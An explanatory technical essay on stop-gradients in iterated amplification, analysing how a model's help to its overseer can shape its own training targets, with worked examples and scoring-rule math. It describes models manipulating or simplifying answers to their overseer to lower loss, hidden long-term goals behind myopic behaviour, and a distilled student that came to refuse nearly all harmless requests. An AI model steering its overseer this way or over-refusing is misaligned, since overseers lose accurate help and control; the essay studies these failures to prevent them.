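# Stop-gradient training in iterated distillation when a model's outputs feed its overseer

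## Training a model to imitate an overseer who consults it

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification, is a proposed way of training an AI model on questions that are too hard for people to answer or grade alone. A person answers a question with the current model's help. The developers then train the model to give the same answer unaided, and the person answers more questions with the improved model's help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei at OpenAI, 2018) presented the method with a first set of small experiments.

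Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a good training signal. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but neither method works for an economic policy, because its results take years to appear. Developers often use something they can measure now, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model that optimises such a proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification instead assumes that people who cannot do a large task can often still split it into smaller ones and do the smallest themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person could split this task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest tasks would be ones like deciding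 whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

### One question, split up

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The *overseer*, here a human, breaks the question into parts, asking the model which design would be more useful, which would cost less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The overseer then reads the model's answers and writes a verdict, which requires deciding which risks are acceptable and how to count benefits to different riders. The method has no outside measure of a good answer, so these value judgments reach the model only through the way the overseer combines its answers.

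The subquestions can be split further. For example, how useful each design would be depends on its likely ridership, its average speeds and waiting times, and which groups of riders it would serve badly. The model will also be given these as separate questions, and the overseer will answer them the same way.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes M for the model and Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human overseer answers a question with access to M. This procedure, called *amplification*, is slow and takes up the overseer's time. In *distillation*, developers avoid both problems by collecting questions with Amp(M)'s answers and training M to go from question to answer in one step. The overseer's answer is the *target*, and the training loss measures how far M's own answer is from it. A *round* is one cycle of collecting targets and training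 the next version of M on them.

The split does not have to be clever. If ten copies of the model working together do even 10 percent better than one, the single copy can still learn from the target. The overseer also does not have to be a human every time. To save labour, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict the overseer's moves (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the answers) and used it to generate the targets.

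### Where perfect imitation leads

The amount of work reflected in each training target could grow quickly. Suppose the overseer always asks three subquestions and every round of distillation succeeds perfectly. M's answers are noise at first, so the overseer ignores them, and the first round teaches M to answer like one person working alone. In the second round the overseer consults that model three times, so each target reflects the work of four people. Each target reflects the work of 13 people in the third round and 29,524 in the tenth. The trained model has to produce the result directly, but it need not retrace the tree of subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it generally would not.

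If the rounds go on forever, the model drops out of the description altogether. A *fixed point* is a model whose answers match what the overseer says after consulting that same model:

M = Amp(M)

Substituting the right-hand side for M gives Amp(Amp(M)), then Amp(Amp(Amp(M))), and so on. The result is an infinite tree of humans consulting humans, which Paul Christiano named *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger uses *imitative amplification* to mean repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M), and takes HCH to be the limit of this procedure.

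To reach this limit, Hubinger assumes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which requires unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. In practice all three are finite, so M will get some answers wrong, and some of those errors will enter the next targets when the overseer consults M.

Knowing the limit also doesn't mean endorsing it, because the people in the tree might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. Hubinger likes that HCH consists entirely of humans, whom the designers can select and instruct, so any optimising in it should come from those humans.

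An amplified overseer can also be used to rate the model's answers. In this *approval-based amplification*, the developers train M to get the highest rating it can, which removes the known endpoint that imitation has. When M imitates the overseer perfectly, it gives the answer that the overseer gave, so one can keep substituting until only humans remain. Under approval training, a perfect score means that M found whatever answer the overseer would rate highest, and nobody can write down in advance what that is. It might be the best analysis of the two transit designs, or it might equally be a bad but persuasive one. Substituting earlier versions of the model into the formula doesn't help, because each layer adds another model that maximises the approval of a human who consults the model below. Hubinger concludes that it looks quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe.

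The exception is when the overseer's "approval" only measures how close the model's answer is to what the overseer would have done before seeing it. Training on that approval is a form of imitation, and HCH may again be the limit.

Training on approval does have advantages over imitation. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so ratings may teach a model faster, and a model free to search for answers that win approval may find ideas that no human in the tree would have had. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a reward learned from the amplified overseer instead of plain imitation. But the model's influence on its overseer is simpler to analyze under imitation. An approval-trained model earns its score by affecting the overseer's opinion of the answer under review. In imitation training, the overseer writes the target independently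 of the model's answer, so the model can influence the overseer only through the help it gives.

### How answers become targets

In ordinary supervised learning, the labels don't depend on the model. A photograph labelled "cat" keeps that label whatever the classifier predicts. In iterated amplification, the model influences its own labels. For example, the model estimates what each of two transit designs would cost, the overseer reads those estimates while writing a verdict on the designs, and the developers then score the model's own verdict against the overseer's. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "chases this moving target", and they consider this an advantage because a better assistant leads to a better target. However, a worse assistant can also lead to a target that is easier to match.

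Little of this happens in practice in its pure form. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and in the 2018 experiments a hand-written program stood in for the human. Looser versions of the loop are in commercial use, however. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in January 2026 that Claude writes synthetic training data and ranks responses, and that the company can use both to train future versions of Claude. Results about HCH do not carry over to this process, because no human consults the model and then writes an answer for it to copy. But the model's outputs still help determine what its successors learn, which is the feature that matters here.

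In a 2020 footnote, Hubinger raised the resulting worry that a non-myopic model might simplify its answers, making them less useful, so that the human who consults it is easier to predict. In Hubinger's usage, a non-myopic model chooses its output by the consequences, while a *myopic* model chooses by some fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH. Posting as evhub (2019) in the discussion under *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger had already described an extreme case, in which the model gives the overseer a blank string. From then on, the model has to predict only what the human would say unaided, and no longer has to predict its own contribution as well.

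Suppose, for example, that a blank reply to the cost question raises the model's loss on that question by 2 units, because the overseer's own answer was not blank. Suppose also that the reply would have fed into ten later targets, and that without it those targets are easier to match, so the loss on each falls by half a unit, or 5 units in all. The model's total loss therefore falls by 3 units, even though the city gets a worse comparison of its transit designs.

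A blank-string model is not a fixed point, because it fails to match its overseer on the cost question and incurs a loss each time the question comes up. Milder simplifications incur less loss. "The two designs cost about the same" may be close enough to the overseer's itemised estimate to lose very little, while leaving the overseer with much less to say in the verdict. Hubinger presented the problem mainly as one of usefulness. He wanted myopia chiefly to rule out deception, and counted solving this problem as a side benefit. But a model that picks its answers for their effect on its overseer is also a safety concern, even if at first it only gives dull answers.

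The problem also arises outside amplification. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that change the odds of the event they forecast. For instance, a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run affects whether its readers withdraw their money. A forecaster who picks the forecast with the best expected score, including the forecast's own effect on the outcome, will generally not report an honest belief. They also examine a procedure that holds the outcome's probabilities fixed, chooses the best forecast for them, lets the world respond, and repeats. If this process converges, the forecast matches the probabilities it brings about. Among such forecasts, the procedure does not favor those that are easier to score well on.

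A *stop-gradient* applies the same idea inside a training program. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then shifts them all in the direction that lowers the loss. In iterated amplification, a change to M's parameters can affect the loss through both M's answer and the target that M helped the overseer write. A stop-gradient tells the software to treat the target as a constant when computing the update, even though the target depends on the parameters. The documentation of JAX, a widely used library for numerical computing, defines the operation as one that returns its input unchanged but is treated as a constant when gradients are computed.

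Programmers routinely use stop-gradients. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives the example of temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its estimate of how promising a situation is by comparing it with a target: the reward just received plus the program's estimate for the next situation. The target depends on the parameters being trained, but the standard update ignores that dependence.

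In iterated amplification, ignoring the target's dependence on the model's outputs means that the update gives the model no credit for making its target easier to match. It is unclear whether this is enough to produce a model that simply *matches* its overseer, giving the answer the overseer would give without steering the overseer's future answers. The model might still *manage* its overseer, shaping its help so that those future answers become easier to match, because removing one source of credit for managing does not rule out other causes.

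### Myopia, stop-gradients, directionality

The vocabulary dates from 2019, when Hubinger used "myopia", Scott Garrabrant used "stop-gradients" and Abram Demski used "directionality" for roughly the same phenomenon. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains the intuition behind each term.

Myopia suggests a learner who plays a game many times with the same players but treats every round as the only one. Such a learner can do badly. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses, a player can win by going straight more often than single-round reasoning recommends, because opponents come to expect it and swerve.

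The term "stop-gradient" fits the standard analysis of games. A player's strategy affects their payoff in two ways, directly through their moves and indirectly because the other players know the strategy and adjust to it. In the usual notion of equilibrium, each player maximises over the direct effect and ignores the indirect one. The term "directionality" is about belief. When a belief and the world disagree, an honest inquirer changes the belief, even though changing the world would make them agree just as well.

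Demski doubted that the terms are fully interchangeable and suggested in the comments on the essay that myopia may be the weaker condition. A larger ambiguity is whether the stop-gradient is in the model's reasoning or in the training code. In Hubinger's 2019 post, it was a property of the trained model's reasoning, meaning that the model plans but its plans don't rely on certain consequences of its answers. An instruction in the training code is much easier to check. Demski pointed out that one can be present without the other, since a model that has learned to pursue its own goals could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

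## What a stop-gradient removes from the training update

In iterated amplification, the model's parameters enter the loss twice, through its own answer and through the help that the overseer reads. Giving each role its own symbol separates the two. Let a be the parameters of the model in training and b the parameters of the model the overseer consults. Let H_b(y) be the probability that an overseer with access to b gives the answer y, and ℓ(a, y) the loss of model a when y is the target. The expected loss is then

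L(a, b) = Σ_y H_b(y) ℓ(a, y)

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses the same two-argument loss for any model whose release changes the data it receives. In one example, a bank's credit model leads customers to open more credit lines.

If the overseer consults the current model, a and b both equal the current parameters θ. By the product rule, the gradient of the loss has two parts:

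∇L(θ, θ) = Σ_y H_θ(y) ∇ℓ(θ, y) + Σ_y ℓ(θ, y) ∇H_θ(y)

The first sum measures how the loss changes when the model's own answer changes and the overseer's answers stay fixed. The second, the *influence term*, measures how the loss changes when the overseer's answers change and the model's own answer stays fixed. A stop-gradient on the target keeps the first sum and removes the influence term.

Computing the influence term from this formula would mean going through every answer the overseer could give. But ∇H equals H times ∇ log H, so the term is also an average over answers that the overseer does give:

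influence term = E_{y ~ H_θ} [ ℓ(θ, y) ∇ log H_θ(y) ]

Each sampled answer adds to the gradient its loss times the parameter direction that would make that answer more likely. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, so high-loss answers become less likely.

Suppose the overseer writes "the two designs cost about the same" half the time, for a loss of 1, and an itemised comparison the other half, for a loss of 5. Suppose also that raising one parameter makes the model's cost estimates vaguer, which increases the probability of the short verdict by 0.1 per unit. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the short verdict and −0.2 for the itemised one. Multiplying each by its loss gives 0.2 and −1, which average to −0.4. Descent on this term therefore raises the parameter, which makes the estimates vaguer without improving the model's own verdict.

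Subtracting the average loss of 3 from both losses first gives −0.4 for each verdict, which removes the noise and leaves the average unchanged. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard trick, which works because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero. The influence term is therefore zero if all the answers the overseer might give are equally easy to match. It is also zero if the overseer ignores the model's help. In both cases, a stop-gradient has nothing to remove.

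### Inside or outside the expectation

A training program does not work through these sums. It takes an answer that the overseer has written, computes the loss on it and differentiates. Over many answers, the average update is

E_{y ~ H_θ} [ ∇ℓ(θ, y) ]

with the gradient inside the expectation. This is the first part alone. The full gradient is ∇ E_{y ~ H_θ} [ ℓ(θ, y) ], with the gradient outside. In ordinary supervised learning the two are equal, because the labels don't depend on the parameters. Here they differ, since moving the gradient inside drops the derivative of the probabilities H_θ(y).

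Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, make this point about a forecaster whose forecasts affect the event they predict. The natural way to train such a forecaster is to collect a forecast, wait for the outcome and differentiate the score on that outcome. They show that this update is, on average, the stop-gradient update, whether it uses one outcome or a batch, so nobody has to write a stop-gradient into the program. A stop-gradient is a convention for describing what the software does. As they also remark, it is not a mathematical function, since no function returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of zero everywhere.

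Programmers can also make the opposite mistake. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often add a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, computed here as an average over the model's own outputs. The developers want the gradient of that average. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that a common implementation instead averages the gradients of the sampled penalties. For the simplest version of the penalty, this update is zero on average, so it only adds noise, and in a small test the divergence grew. They name two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, among the projects the mistake may affect.

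In their repair, the program multiplies the sampled penalty, under a stop-gradient, by the log-probability of the output and differentiates the product, which yields the full gradient. *Storchastic* (2021), a framework for this kind of calculation, also treats the stop-gradient as necessary for building such losses and defines the operator formally. A stop-gradient in training code therefore does not show that the influence term is missing. An auditor has to check which quantity it covers and what multiplies that quantity.

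### Stored text and soft targets

In the basic form of iterated amplification, a human types an answer and the developers store it as text. The training software computes gradients by working backwards through the steps of a computation, but it can't go back past the stored text, which doesn't record how the answer would have changed under slightly different parameters. The same is true if another language model replaces the human and the developers keep only the words it picked, because picking a word is a discrete step with no useful derivative. Distillation on stored text therefore never computes the influence term, so adding a stop-gradient would not change the update.

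Two changes together would let the gradient reach the model's parameters through the target. First, a learned predictor would replace the human, like the second model that Christiano and colleagues trained to save labour. Second, both the help given to the predictor and the target it produces would be *soft* outputs, meaning probabilities over all possible next words instead of one chosen word. The software would then, by default, work back from the loss through the target, the predictor and the help to the model's parameters.

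This is a second, often better, way to compute the influence term. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) compares the sampled form above with an estimator that differentiates through the data. Both are correct on average in its worked example, but the sampled form is noisier and becomes less reliable when the model's influence is strong. A developer who forgets the stop-gradient on a soft path would therefore be optimising the influence term fairly efficiently.

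Language-model developers already face such paths in *self-distillation*, where one model is both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra context, such as feedback on an earlier attempt, and the student learns to produce the same probabilities without it. Because the two share all their parameters, an update could change either one's probabilities to match the other's. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) put a stop-gradient on the teacher to keep it from moving towards the student and ignoring the extra context. The blank-string model fails in much the same way, with the two sides agreeing because the better-informed one has become less informative.

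*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also detaches the teacher. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains towards a blend of teacher and student, with a mixing weight that depends on how much they disagree. It holds the entire blend constant, including the weight. The paper says this simplifies the mathematics, because the software no longer has to differentiate a complicated normalising factor.

### What the term does when developers keep it

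A related method, *on-policy distillation*, allows a direct comparison of training with and without an influence term. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) based on what the student has written so far. An early token therefore affects the student's later targets, much as a model's help affects an overseer's later answers.

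Developers can train on this data in two ways. *Token-level* training treats the student's text as fixed and corrects each next-token prediction separately. *Sequence-level* training follows the full gradient of the disagreement over the whole answer, so it also credits early tokens for making later agreement easier. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the two can have the same loss but produce different updates, because the token-level update is "only a semi-gradient". A loss curve alone therefore doesn't show which one a developer used.

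Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that the extra credit makes sequence-level training behave like token-level training with a distorted teacher. The distorted teacher's probability for each possible next token is the original teacher's probability multiplied by exp(−D), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. D is how much the student and teacher would disagree over the rest of the answer after that token. If the original teacher opens with a helpful reply 90 percent of the time and a refusal 10 percent of the time, and D is 5 after the helpful opening and 0.5 after the refusal, the distorted teacher refuses about 91 percent of the time.

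Strauss and colleagues saw something like this when they distilled Qwen3-8B, an open language model, into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and tested both on harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the requests, while the student refused nearly all of them after sequence-level training. Token-level training did not cause this problem. They also proved that sequence-level training can take exponentially longer to succeed on the simple task of finding a path through a branching tree. However, they found conditions under which favouring future agreement may help.

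This is the best available evidence that an influence term can damage a model in practice, though the setting differs importantly from iterated amplification. The teacher is a separate model with fixed parameters. The student can change the text the teacher continues, but it does not advise the teacher.

Engineers also have a practical reason to drop the term, because it can make training noisier. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a discount setting that runs from 0, where a token gets credit only for agreement at its own position, to 1, which gives the full gradient. Doubling the length of an answer multiplies the worst-case bound on the noise by 4 when the setting is 0 and by 16 when it is 1. In a toy experiment, the model trained with the full gradient drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target.

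The student's outputs still influence the teacher after the term is dropped. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher continued student answers that had been cut off 200 tokens after they began repeating themselves. In 93 percent of cases, the teacher kept up the repetition. Its probabilities then serve as targets that favor more repetition, so the student can learn to repeat itself even though no part of the update rewards it for leading the teacher to do so.

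### How the influence term comes back

Policy gradients are the likeliest way for a developer to restore the term by accident. In these methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, the model samples an output and receives a score, and the update makes outputs with good scores more likely. They need no derivative of whatever produced the score. Let h be the help that the model gives the overseer, and M_θ(h) the model's own probability of giving it. The parameters affect the overseer's answer only through h, so the influence term also equals

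E [ ℓ(θ, y) ∇ log M_θ(h) ]

The formula no longer contains the human's response probabilities, so we can estimate the whole influence term without knowing how the human responds. We need only a log of the help, scored by how well the model then matched the overseer. Treutlein and Hudson therefore warn that policy gradients on the full score train a forecaster to take into account the effect of its own forecast.

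Learned values can have the same result. Suppose the developers train a second network to predict the score of each possible forecast, using forecasts drawn at random, and then publish the forecast with the highest predicted score. Each recorded score already includes the world's reaction to the forecast, so the predictions will converge on scores that include it, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. No gradient passes through the world, so there is nowhere to put a stop-gradient.

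In iterated amplification, whether training rewards the model for influencing its overseer depends largely on which losses the score covers. The overseer writes the target for the cost question without seeing the model's answer that will be graded, so a learned value that covers only that loss doesn't reward influence. If the value of a piece of help also includes the losses on later questions that the help fed into, it includes the influence term again.

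Izzo and colleagues restore the term with an algorithm called performative gradient descent (PerfGD). They assume that the data follow a known type of distribution, described by a few quantities such as its mean. After each release of a model, they estimate those quantities and compare past releases to estimate how the quantities change with each model parameter. They then put the estimated response into the sampled formula and add the result to the ordinary gradient.

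This requires at least as many past releases as the model has parameters. Hamaguchi and colleagues say that PerfGD's guarantees mainly cover a single bell-shaped distribution in one dimension, and that their own method needs weaker assumptions. But the main version of their method releases two slightly altered models per parameter at every step. Neither method is practical with billions of parameters and a human overseer, so neither is likely to reintroduce the influence term by accident.

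*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a less demanding approach that is closer to what could happen in distillation. The approach first fits an explicit model of how the data respond to the parameters, then optimises the loss as though the fitted model were true. A learned predictor of the overseer that takes the assistant's help as input is such a model. Training the assistant through this predictor without a stop-gradient would amount to the second stage.

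These researchers have good reasons to restore the term. A bank that charges risky customers more interest may cause some of the defaults it predicts, and it should count those when choosing a model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the lowest loss after the data have changed in response to the model as the owner's usual goal. In iterated amplification, though, lowering the loss by making the overseer's answers simpler benefits nobody.

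### Reward instead of imitation

When developers train the model on the overseer's ratings instead of its answers, the gradient still has two parts. One part reinforces answers that the overseer rates highly with the help it was given. The other reinforces help that leads the overseer to rate answers more generously.

The change matters because a human's rating has no derivative. Developers will normally need policy gradients or something similar just to compute the first part, so they lose the protection that stored text gives automatically. Keeping the influence term out now depends on which outputs receive which reward. If a program treats the answers to the subquestions and the final verdict as one episode and applies the final rating to all of them, it rewards every piece of help for its effect on the overseer. To avoid this, developers would have to apply the rating only to the answer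 under review.

Even then, the first part rewards bad but persuasive answers, and a stop-gradient on the overseer's help cannot fix that. Decoupled approval, which samples the action taken and the action rated independently, addresses a related problem. Calling a method imitation also doesn't settle whether it has an influence term. Strauss and colleagues note that sequence-level distillation is itself a policy-gradient method, with the teacher's agreement as the reward.

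### Two channels

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* describes the same split without algebra. A network's parameters affect its total loss through a "legitimate" channel, the quality of its prediction on the current question, and an "illegitimate" channel, the effect of its answer on other questions in the training data. Supervised learning optimises only through the legitimate channel.

Demski imagines a network that could answer one question slightly worse and thereby make a second question much easier. The extra loss on the first question weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The improvement on the second strengthens the parts that take advantage of the easier question. Those need not be the parts that made it easier, so they can benefit without incurring the extra loss. Meanwhile, parts that simply answer the first question well grow stronger and can eventually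 take over.

Training can still strengthen the manipulation by chance. If the same parts of the network happen to both make the second question easy and answer it, their gain on the second question can outweigh their loss on the first. Demski considers this arrangement fragile, because any other part that can give the easy answer equally well will take a share of the gain. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on this coincidence, because it explicitly tracks how much an action helps later and so can strengthen the parts that made the second question easy.

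## Stable and optimal imitators compared

Dropping the influence term changes where training can end up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) defined the two possible endpoints for any model whose predictions affect the data it later has to predict, and both definitions carry over to distillation. As before, L(a, b) is the loss of model a on targets that the overseer writes with help from model b.

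A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the targets that θ_S gives rise to:

L(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ L(a, θ_S) for every model a

A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better when each one faces the targets that it would itself give rise to:

L(θ_O, θ_O) ≤ L(a, a) for every model a

To test a model M for stability, developers would collect targets from Amp(M), train a new model on them as well as they could, and check whether its loss on those targets was lower than M's. To test M for optimality, they would have to run amplification separately with every model they could have trained and compare the losses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that one can therefore check a single model for stability but not for optimality. Neither property implies the other. The optimal model's loss is never higher than the stable model's, because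 the optimal model has the lowest loss of all the candidates, including the stable model.

Training with a stop-gradient can settle only where the part of the gradient it keeps is zero, as it is at a stable model. The full gradient also includes the influence term, so training on it can settle only where the two parts cancel, as they do at an optimal model. Training can also settle at a boundary where these conditions fail, for instance when a probability has reached 1 and cannot rise further. These conditions do not show that training will reach either model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that most convergence proofs assume that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in the data.

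### An overseer who listens half the time

Suppose the overseer has to say whether the first of the two transit designs is better, and asks the model for an opinion beforehand. Half the time the overseer repeats the model's answer. The other half, the overseer ignores it and says "yes" 60 percent of the time. If the model says "yes" with probability p, the overseer says "yes" with probability

f = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.5p

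Let the loss be squared error, which is (1 − p)² when the overseer says "yes" and p² when the overseer says "no". The average loss is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² measures the mismatch between the model's probability and the overseer's. The term f(1 − f) measures the overseer's randomness, which is largest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and zero when the overseer always gives the same answer. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for f reduces the whole expression to 0.3 − 0.1p.

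If training holds the targets fixed, the overseer's randomness is a constant, so the model can reduce its loss only by reducing the mismatch. The mismatch is zero when p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. The remaining loss of 0.24 comes entirely from the overseer's randomness. The model says "yes" exactly as often as its overseer does, which in this case is also as often as the overseer would have alone.

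If training takes the model's influence into account, the loss of 0.3 − 0.1p keeps falling until p = 1, where it is 0.20. The model then always says "yes", but the overseer does so only 80 percent of the time. This mismatch adds 0.04 to the loss, but the part due to the overseer's randomness falls by more, from 0.24 to 0.16. The model therefore has a lower loss than one that matches the overseer exactly, and it has moved the overseer's verdicts by 20 percentage points.

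The two parts of the gradient with respect to p explain this. The part that a stop-gradient keeps is 2(p − f), or p − 0.6. The other part, the influence term, is 0.5(1 − 2p), or 0.5 − p. Their sum is −0.1 for every p, so descent on the full gradient always raises p. At p = 0.6 the first part is zero, and the influence term alone pushes the model away from the accurate answer.

At p = 1, the overseer says "yes" 80 percent of the time. Retraining on those fixed targets moves the model to its best response, p = 0.8, which has a loss of 0.16 on them. But the overseer says "yes" only 70 percent of the time when the model is less confident, so the loss on the new targets is 0.22. The next rounds give p = 0.7 with a loss of 0.23 and p = 0.65 with a loss of 0.235, approaching p = 0.6 with a loss of 0.24. In every round, p gets closer to the overseer's actual rate of "yes" while the loss gets worse.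 A developer who watched only the loss would think training was failing, and one who chose among finished models by their loss would pick p = 1.

The example is extreme because the overseer copies the model so often. Perdomo and colleagues solved a general version, in which a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. The values below come from applying their formulas to an overseer who copies the model's answer some share of the time and otherwise says "yes" with probability 0.6.

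| Share of answers copied | Stable p | Optimal p | Overseer's "yes" rate at the optimum | Loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.239 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The stable model has a loss of 0.240 in every row. When the overseer copies a quarter of the answers, exaggerating lowers the model's loss by about 0.001, a difference that ordinary training noise could easily hide. Both the reduction in loss and the distortion grow quickly as the overseer relies more on the model.

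### Why a stable prediction is an accurate one

In the example, the stable model's probability matched the overseer's. This holds for any loss that is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Squared error and the log loss used to train language models are both strictly proper once their signs are flipped so that higher is better.

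Write S(p, q) for the expected score of prediction p when outcomes follow the probabilities q, and f(p) for the probabilities that result from predicting p. The claim, which both Treutlein and Hudson and Oesterheld and colleagues prove, is that p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*), in other words when it is a fixed point. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let q = f(p*), and keep q fixed from here on.
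2. By definition, p* is stable exactly when it maximises S(p, q) over all predictions p.
3. Because S is strictly proper, the only prediction that maximises S(p, q) is q itself. So p* is stable exactly when p* = q = f(p*).

The scoring rule must be strictly proper. A rule that gives every prediction the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it makes every prediction stable, accurate or not. The proof also assumes that the model can output any probability. If it cannot, a stable model is only the best available match to its targets.

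An accurate prediction can still be harmful. In the example, the overseer still copies half of the model's answers at p = 0.6, so the model would change the verdicts if it answered differently. Stability only guarantees that the model couldn't match its present targets better by answering differently.

### Who moves first

Demski's comparison between stop-gradients and games becomes exact in the "oracle game" that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. One player, the predictor, chooses the prediction p, and the other chooses q. The predictor's payoff is S(p, q). The other player's payoff is S(q, f(p)), so that player does best by setting q to f(p), the probabilities that the prediction brings about. In distillation, the predictor is the model in training and q is the overseer's pattern of answers.

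In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player does the best it can, taking the other's choice as given. In equilibrium here, the predictor plays p = q and the other player plays q = f(p), so the equilibria are exactly the stable predictions. This holds even if the overseer isn't a strategic player, as long as its answers respond to the model and the predictor treats them as given.

If the predictor instead moves first and knows how the other player will respond, it chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)), which is performative optimality. Economists call this setup a *Stackelberg game*. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that does best by anticipating how customers will adjust their finances to its credit model.

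In the example with the half-listening overseer, p = 0.6 and q = 0.6 form a Nash equilibrium. The pair p = 1 and q = 0.8 does not, because a predictor that took q = 0.8 as given would switch to p = 0.8. Always saying "yes" (p = 1) is worthwhile only for a predictor that can commit to it and rely on the overseer to respond.

### How far optimal predictions stray

Exaggeration can also be optimal under log loss. For the same overseer, the best prediction is about 0.82, compared with 1 under squared error, and the overseer then says "yes" about 71 percent of the time. The prediction is 11 percentage points too high, but its loss is 0.638, lower than the 0.673 at the stable point. The best prediction stops short of 1 because log loss is infinite when a certain prediction turns out wrong.

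Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance of happening, they construct a pattern of influence in which that point is the only fixed point but some other prediction scores higher. The idea of the proof is that if the world followed every prediction perfectly, all predictions would be accurate, and the more extreme ones would tend to score higher because they leave less uncertainty about the outcome. If the world follows predictions slightly less than perfectly, an extreme prediction is no longer accurate but keeps most of its advantage.

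They also ask how often this happens. Suppose the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a distribution that produces smooth patterns and does not concentrate on particular values or slopes. Then, with probability one, no interior fixed point (one where every outcome has some chance of happening) is optimal. The accuracy part of the gradient is already zero at an interior fixed point, so the point can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. For the half-listening overseer, this would require a fixed point at exactly p = 0.5, where "yes" and "no" give the model the same loss.

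This is a result about exact equality, and a tiny influence may cause only a tiny error. For squared error and two possible answers, their bound on the error of an optimal prediction is

|p − f| ≤ (strength of influence) × |p − 0.5|

where the strength of influence is how much f can change per unit change in p. In the example the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues have a comparable bound on the distance between stable and optimal models in general. It grows with the model's influence on the data and shrinks when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum.

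To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear patterns of influence over five possible outcomes and computed the optimal prediction under a squared-error rule for each. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance between the predicted and actual sets of probabilities was 0.100. The error was above 0.076 in half the runs and above 0.138 in a quarter. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10 percent are common in this setting. The location of the fixed point predicted the size of the error somewhat better than the strength of the influence did. Because the patterns were random, the results show that large errors don't require a contrived example, but they don't estimate how people respond to an AI assistant.

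When there are only two possible outcomes, developers could in principle choose a better scoring rule and do without the stop-gradient. If the strength of the prediction's influence has a known limit, some rule makes the optimal prediction as accurate as one likes. But such a rule has to penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and an overseer who writes in ordinary language has far more than three possible answers.

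*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related impossibility result and suggests getting around it by scoring only an estimate of the mismatch. In the example, this means keeping (p − f)² and discarding f(1 − f), so the model gains nothing from a more predictable overseer. For yes-or-no questions, two independent answers from the overseer would be enough to estimate (p − f)². If y₁ and y₂ are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − f)².

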